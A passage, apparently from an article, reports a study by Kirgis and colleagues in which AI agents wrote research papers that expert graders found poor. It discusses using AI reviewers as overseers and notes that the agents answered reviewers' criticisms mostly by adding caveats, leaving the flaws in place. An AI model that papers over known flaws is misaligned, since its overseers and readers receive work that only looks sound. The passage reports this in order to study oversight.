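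Ordinary peer review might have been less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests at the NeurIPS conference, which suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Their own graders had spent months on the same questions as the AI-written papers and were confident in their verdicts. But the graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the AI-written papers unambiguously poor. They invite other experts to judge the papers.

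The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An overseer with less expertise could thus have rejected both papers by relying on the AI reviews. To approve a paper on the same basis, she would need to know that these reviewers accept good work and don't miss serious flaws. So far, the way to find that out is to compare their verdicts with those of experts, which is slow because specialists need days to grade a single paper this thoroughly.
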